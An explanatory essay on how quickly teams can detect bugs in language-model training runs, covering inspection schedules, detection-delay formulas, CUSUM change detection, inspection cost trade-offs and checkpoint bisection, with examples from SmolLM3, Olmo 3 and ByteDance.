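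Reading outputs did not find this bug, and it is hard to see how it could have, because a model a tenth of the way through training makes many mistakes anyway and no reader knows how many to expect. A blind comparison with SmolLM2's outputs could in principle have shown the gap, but only with a lot of reading. If the bug had lowered accuracy on some test from 50% to 48%, detecting the drop would take about 7,700 questions per model, with the usual 5% false-alarm rate and 80% power. A program can mark that many answers without anyone reading them.

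More frequent tests would probably not have helped much either. Hugging Face usually saved a checkpoint every two hours, and for SmolLM3 each checkpoint triggered an automatic evaluation, so about two dozen sets of scores had come in before the team saw the problem.

Later in the same project, the team did find a bug by talking to SmolLM3, which had been fine-tuned to act as an assistant. Its evaluation scores looked fine, but it ignored personas, such as a pirate, requested in the system message (the standing instructions that precede a conversation). A processing error had deleted those instructions from every training example. Fixing the error did not change the scores. Hugging Face now advises teams always to talk to their models, even when the scores look good. The failure affected a high fraction of conversations with a persona and none of the others, so a reader who never tried a persona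 would not have found it.

### The average delay

The detection delay is the amount of training between a bug's first visible effect and when someone notices it. Suppose the team reads n outputs after every T tokens of training, and the bug affects a constant fraction p of outputs once it appears. At each inspection, the team then catches the bug with probability q = 1 − (1 − p)^n.

If the bug is equally likely to appear at any point between two inspections, the wait until the next one is T/2 on average. That inspection may miss it. The average number of inspections needed is 1/q, for the same reason that the average number of outputs until the first failure is 1/p. All but the first of them add a full interval, so

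mean detection delay = T/2 + (1/q − 1) × T = T × (1/q − 1/2)

Suppose a team reads 50 outputs every 100 billion training tokens. If 1% of outputs show the failure, each check has a 39.5% chance of finding it, and the mean delay before the team sees it is about 200 billion tokens. If 0.1% of outputs show it, the chance per check is 4.9% and the mean delay is 2 trillion tokens.

Hugging Face's *SmolLM3* (2025) reports that the final run covered 11.2 trillion tokens in 24 days. At that speed, 100 billion tokens take about five hours, so the team would read about 230 outputs a day, which is nearly four hours' work. On average, the team would find the 1% bug after ten hours and the 0.1% bug after just over four days.

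Some bugs take much longer than average to find. With this schedule, one in twenty of the 0.1% bugs would go undetected through 60 inspections, which is 6 trillion tokens, or more than half the run. A bug that enters late in the run may remain in the finished model, and may even persist across several releases, as ChatGPT's goblin habit did.

For a bug present from the first step, the mean delay is T/q instead, because the wait for the first inspection is a whole interval rather than half of one. Both documented bugs were of this kind. In each case, engineers had just changed the code, which is when mistakes are most likely, so it makes sense to look more often early in a run. In pretraining, the long first phase in which a model learns from raw text, very early outputs are gibberish even when nothing is wrong. A reader can start much sooner when the run begins from a fluent model, as it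 did in 2019.

### The same reading in more or fewer sessions

A team usually has a limited amount of time for reading, and has to decide how to divide it. Let r be the number of outputs read per unit of training. A session after every interval T then contains rT outputs, of which x = rpT are affected on average. (If the reader misses some failures, p should be multiplied by reader sensitivity.)

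For small p, the chance that a session catches the bug is about 1 − e^(−x). Substituting this for q gives

mean delay = T × [1/(1 − e^(−x)) − 1/2] = (T/2) × (1 + e^(−x))/(1 − e^(−x))

The last fraction is the hyperbolic cotangent of x/2, written coth(x/2). Since T equals x/(rp), the mean delay is

(1/(rp)) × (x/2) × coth(x/2)

The first factor, 1/(rp), is how much training passes while the team reads 1/p outputs, the average number needed to find one failure. No schedule can make the delay shorter than this without more reading. The rest of the expression is how many times longer the delay becomes when the team groups its reading into sessions. It approaches 1 as the sessions get smaller. At x = 1 it is 1.08, so the delay is 8% longer than the minimum, and at x = 3 the delay is 66% longer.

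When x is below about 1, most sessions contain no affected output, so splitting the same amount of reading into shorter, more frequent sessions hardly helps the team find one sooner. When x is 3, a typical session contains several failures. The first is enough to reveal the bug, so the time spent reading the others would have been better used in an earlier session.

The table keeps the total amount of reading the same throughout, at one output per 2 billion tokens.

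| Interval between sessions | Outputs per session | Mean delay if p = 100% | Mean delay if p = 1% | Mean delay if p = 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 billion tokens | 5 | 5 billion | 200 billion | 2.0 trillion |
| 100 billion | 50 | 50 billion | 200 billion | 2.0 trillion |
| 200 billion | 100 | 100 billion | 220 billion | 2.0 trillion |
| 600 billion | 300 | 300 billion | 330 billion | 2.0 trillion |
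| 2 trillion | 1,000 | 1 trillion | 1 trillion | 2.2 trillion |

For the rarest bug, the schedule makes almost no difference. A team that reads 1,000 outputs every 2 trillion tokens finds it nearly as soon as one that reads five outputs every 10 billion tokens. But the first team takes 200 times as long as the second to find a bug like the reversed reward. Short, frequent sessions catch common bugs much sooner without making rare ones harder to find. The main reason to prefer longer, less frequent sessions is the overhead of each one, such as loading a checkpoint and generating the outputs.

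### Bugs that grow

A reversed reward changes the model a little with every step, so the fraction of affected outputs, p, starts near zero and rises. An engineer who reads ten outputs has about a one in two chance of seeing a failure when p is 7%, and a 95% chance only once p reaches 26%.

If the share of explicit outputs in the 2019 run rose steadily from zero to 100% over the first 200,000 episodes, reading ten outputs every 50,000 episodes would have been plenty to catch a bug growing that fast. The reader would have had a 94% chance of seeing an explicit output at the first session, when the share was 25%, and would almost certainly have seen one by the second.

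Slower growth gives the reader more chances to notice the bug. If p doubles between one session and the next, the earlier sessions combined contain about as many failures as the latest one. A reader of ten outputs per session then has a 95% chance of noticing the bug by the time p reaches about 14%, rather than the 26% required with a single session.

Reading more outputs speeds up detection less when a bug is becoming more frequent than when its frequency is constant. Suppose p rises by one percentage point every 100 billion tokens and the team reads one output per 2 billion tokens, spread evenly. The chance that the bug is still unnoticed after t tokens is e^(−rgt²/2), where r is the number of outputs read per token and g is the growth in p per token. The mean delay is √(π/(2rg)), or about 180 billion tokens in this example. Reading four times as many outputs only halves the delay, because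 the team is then looking at an earlier stage, when fewer outputs show the bug. If p were constant, it would cut the delay to a quarter.

### False alarms over many looks

False alarms are not a problem when an output is plainly broken, because the team can confirm the failure by reading it. They are a problem when inspections compare word counts or tone scores. If each inspection has a 5% false-alarm rate, a run with 112 inspections will produce five or six false alarms on average, with only a 0.3% chance of producing none.

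The team could divide the 5% by 112, as with the Bonferroni correction for many words, but it would then judge each inspection only on that inspection's outputs. The cumulative sum method, or CUSUM, instead keeps a running total across inspections.

1. For each new output, work out how many times as likely it is if the change has happened as if it hasn't, and take the natural logarithm.
2. Add the result to the running total.
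3. If the total falls below zero, set it back to zero.
4. Raise the alarm when the total reaches a fixed threshold.

For a rise in flattery of 0.1 standard deviations, an output one standard deviation above the old average adds 0.095 to the total, and an average output subtracts 0.005. Until flattery rises, the total drifts back to zero. After that, it climbs by an average of 0.005 per output.

The mathematician Gary Lorden proposed judging such methods by two numbers, as *Beyond boundaries* (2024) recounts. One is γ, the average number of outputs before a false alarm. The other is the average delay in the worst case, whatever the moment of the change and whatever came before it. Lorden's bound gives the shortest delay that any method can achieve, and when γ is large it is approximately

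ln γ / D

D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average evidence per output after the change. To keep false alarms to one in γ outputs, a detector has to collect ln γ units of evidence before it stops, which takes about ln γ / D outputs. CUSUM with a threshold of ln γ approaches this minimum.

Reading one output per 2 billion tokens means reading 5,600 outputs over an 11.2-trillion-token run. Setting γ at 100,000 keeps the chance of a false alarm during the run to about 5% and makes ln γ 11.5. For a shift of 0.1 standard deviations, D is 0.005, so detection takes about 2,300 outputs, or 4.6 trillion tokens. A small change of tone could go undetected for about 40% of the run, even if the team kept perfect records. For a shift of half a standard deviation, D is 0.125, and detection takes about 92 outputs, or 180 billion tokens.

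Delays are much shorter when each observation provides more evidence. *Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset* (2026) applies Lorden's bound to detecting the point in an answer where a model starts inventing things, using 33 measurements per token. The estimated D was about 3.5 per token, 700 times the D for the small shift in tone. If one false alarm is allowed per 100 tokens, the shortest possible delay is about 1.3 tokens.

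### What an inspection is worth

More frequent inspections cost more but waste less training. Let c be the cost of one inspection, λ the average number of bugs that appear per hour of training, and d the cost of each hour that a bug goes unnoticed. If every inspection catches any bug that is present, the mean delay is T/2, and the total cost per hour of training is

c/T + λ × d × T/2

The first term falls as T grows and the second rises. The sum is lowest where its derivative, −c/T² + λd/2, is zero, which gives

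T = √(2c/(λd))

Take a run like SmolLM3's, with 384 chips for 24 days, or 576 hours. At an assumed price of $2 per chip-hour, an hour of training costs $768. Assume that one serious bug appears per run and that all training after it is worthless, so λ is 1/576 and d is $768. An inspection consists of 50 outputs read by an engineer who costs $100 an hour, plus a little computing, for a total of $100. Then

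T = √(2 × 100 × 576/768) = √150, or about 12 hours

That means 47 inspections, which cost $4,700, and an expected $4,700 of lost training. Weekly inspections would cost about $340 but lose $64,500 of training on average, while hourly inspections would cost $57,600 and lose less than $400 of training. The exact interval isn't critical, because doubling or halving the best one raises the total by only a quarter.

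By comparison, Hugging Face counts 46,080 chip-hours for the reset and the debugging, which is about $92,000 at the assumed price.

The interval should be shorter if inspections can miss the bug. With 50 outputs per inspection and p at 1%, the T/2 in the calculation becomes 2.03 × T, and the best interval falls from 12 hours to six. More expensive runs should also be inspected more often, though the interval shrinks only with the square root of the cost. Using 100 times as many chips would cut the 12-hour interval to a little over an hour.

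The most doubtful figure in the example is d. A reversed reward or a faulty start can make all later training worthless, but a fault in one output per thousand probably doesn't, because a little extra training may correct it. If such a fault wastes only 1% of the value of each hour, d falls to about $8 and the best interval for the same inspection becomes ten times longer, before allowing for missed bugs.

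A team can also lower λ by checking its software before the run starts. *Plumbline* (Wen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system at Amazon that tests each part of the process separately, from the formatting of the training data to the model that finally runs for users, against a reference that doesn't come from the code under test. In September and October 2026 it found 61 problems in three sets of training software used with five models, and 32 of them produced no error message. Some of the checks include a planted fault and pass only if they catch it, much like planting known failures among a reader's outputs. If such testing removed three-quarters of the bugs, the team could inspect half as often for the same balance of costs.

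### Saving checkpoints is not the same as reading them

Teams save checkpoints mainly so that they can resume training after a crash. Hugging Face learned to back up its checkpoints while training an earlier model, StarCoder. On the last day of training, a cleanup command left over from old tests deleted the whole checkpoint folder, but a copy from the day before limited the loss to one day.

A saved checkpoint shortens the detection delay only if someone generates outputs from it and looks at them. Checkpoints can also help a team find out when a known bug began, which helps identify the change that caused it and shows how far back the run has to go. SmolLM3's bug was there from the start, so the team had no clean checkpoint to return to. If a bug enters halfway through a run, a team can resume from the last checkpoint before it and keep half of the work.

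Repeated halving finds that checkpoint quickly. The engineer tests the checkpoint in the middle of the run. If it shows the bug, the bug began in the first half; otherwise, it began in the second. The engineer then tests the middle of that half, and continues until only one interval between saved checkpoints remains. For a run with N intervals, this takes log₂ N tests, rounded up.

Developers of open models differ greatly in how many checkpoints they publish. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) gives the spacing between checkpoints for Olmo 3 7B, from the research institute Ai2, and for Apertus 8B. Hugging Face says it published a SmolLM3 checkpoint every 40,000 steps.

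| Model | Tokens between published checkpoints | Length of training covered | Intervals | Tests to date a bug |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 7B, first stage | 4 billion | 5.9 trillion | about 1,400 | 11 |
| SmolLM3 | 94 billion | 11.2 trillion | about 120 | 7 |
| Apertus 8B | 210 billion | 15 trillion | about 70 | 7 |

*Tracing Morphology, Semantics, and Divergence in Language Acquisition* (2026) reports that Olmo 3's first stage ended at step 1,413,814. Eleven tests would narrow the start of a bug to about 1,000 of those steps. For Apertus, seven tests would narrow it to 210 billion tokens. The Olmo 3 search takes four more tests and is about 50 times as precise. A team's private checkpoints may be closer together than the published ones. At SmolLM3's training speed, saving every two hours produces one checkpoint per 39 billion tokens.

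Saved checkpoints can miss the very beginning of a run. *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining* (2025) points out that the first checkpoint of an Olmo model comes after 4 billion tokens, which is probably too late to show how one basic ability emerges. Later checkpoints can also be missing. Ai2 released only the final few post-training checkpoints for *Olmo 3.1 32B Instruct* because of a problem with saving them.

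### How much reading each halving takes

One wrong test result sends the rest of the search into the wrong half of the checkpoints. A visible failure shows that a checkpoint has the bug, but an affected checkpoint can also produce a clean sample by chance. If a test has a 5% chance of missing the bug on an affected checkpoint, the chance that all 11 tests are right can be as low as 57%.

To keep the total risk below 5%, each test can have a risk of at most 0.45%. Testing for a bug in 10% of outputs then requires reading 52 outputs per test and at most 572 in all, which takes nearly ten hours. For a bug in 1% of outputs, the numbers rise to 537 per test and up to 5,900 in all, or almost 100 hours. The reader would usually read fewer, because they can stop at the first failure at an affected checkpoint.

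The search requires reading far fewer outputs when a prompt is known to trigger the bug. If the prompt produces the bug half the time, ten outputs per test are enough, and 11 tests take 110 outputs. If the bug grew gradually, the same prompt may produce it less often at earlier checkpoints. The search then finds roughly when the bug became common enough for the test to detect, rather than when it began.

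Halving also requires a bug to persist once it appears. *Flashback*, a demonstration that lets users search recorded training runs for planted faults, gives the example of a single flipped bit, which is wrong at exactly one step. Someone who checks only whether each step is bad will find nothing wrong at nearly all of them, and won't learn whether to look earlier or later. They have to check whether anything has gone wrong at or before each step, which they can do from saved weights only if the fault had a lasting effect on the model.

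Scores on small tests can fluctuate even when there is no bug. *Building a Unified Inline Code Editing Model for GitHub Copilot* (2026) tracks two training runs on a quick test of 19 items. Scores ranged from 14 to 19 and moved up and down between neighbouring checkpoints. An engineer who treated a score below 17 as the sign of a bug could easily be misled by this noise and search the wrong part of the run.

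When single checkpoints are this noisy, using all of them is safer than halving. *How Large Language Models Get Stuck* (2026) applied CUSUM and other methods to all the saved checkpoints to find when a model began to distinguish grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones. Saving the weights at every step would have taken too much storage and computing, so the researchers saved often at the start, when behaviour changes fast, and less often later.

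Some faults leave traces long before they affect any output. At ByteDance, the company behind TikTok, a warning appeared after more than 3,000 steps of a training run on about a thousand chips, and experts then spent five days on experiments without finding the cause. Zhou, Zhao and colleagues (2026, *OpGuard*) found when the fault began by comparing the run with a correct one, number by number. The loss in the two runs was identical at step 3,080 and differed by about 0.00001 at step 3,081. The first calculation that didn't match exactly led them to the faulty code, where a timing error had corrupted a few numbers on one chip. Their system has since cut such searches from days to minutes.

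This comparison finds errors in how the software carries out a calculation, if the reference run is correct. It would have missed OpenAI's reversed reward if both runs had the same reversed sign, because all their numbers would have matched while the model learned to write the worst text it could.
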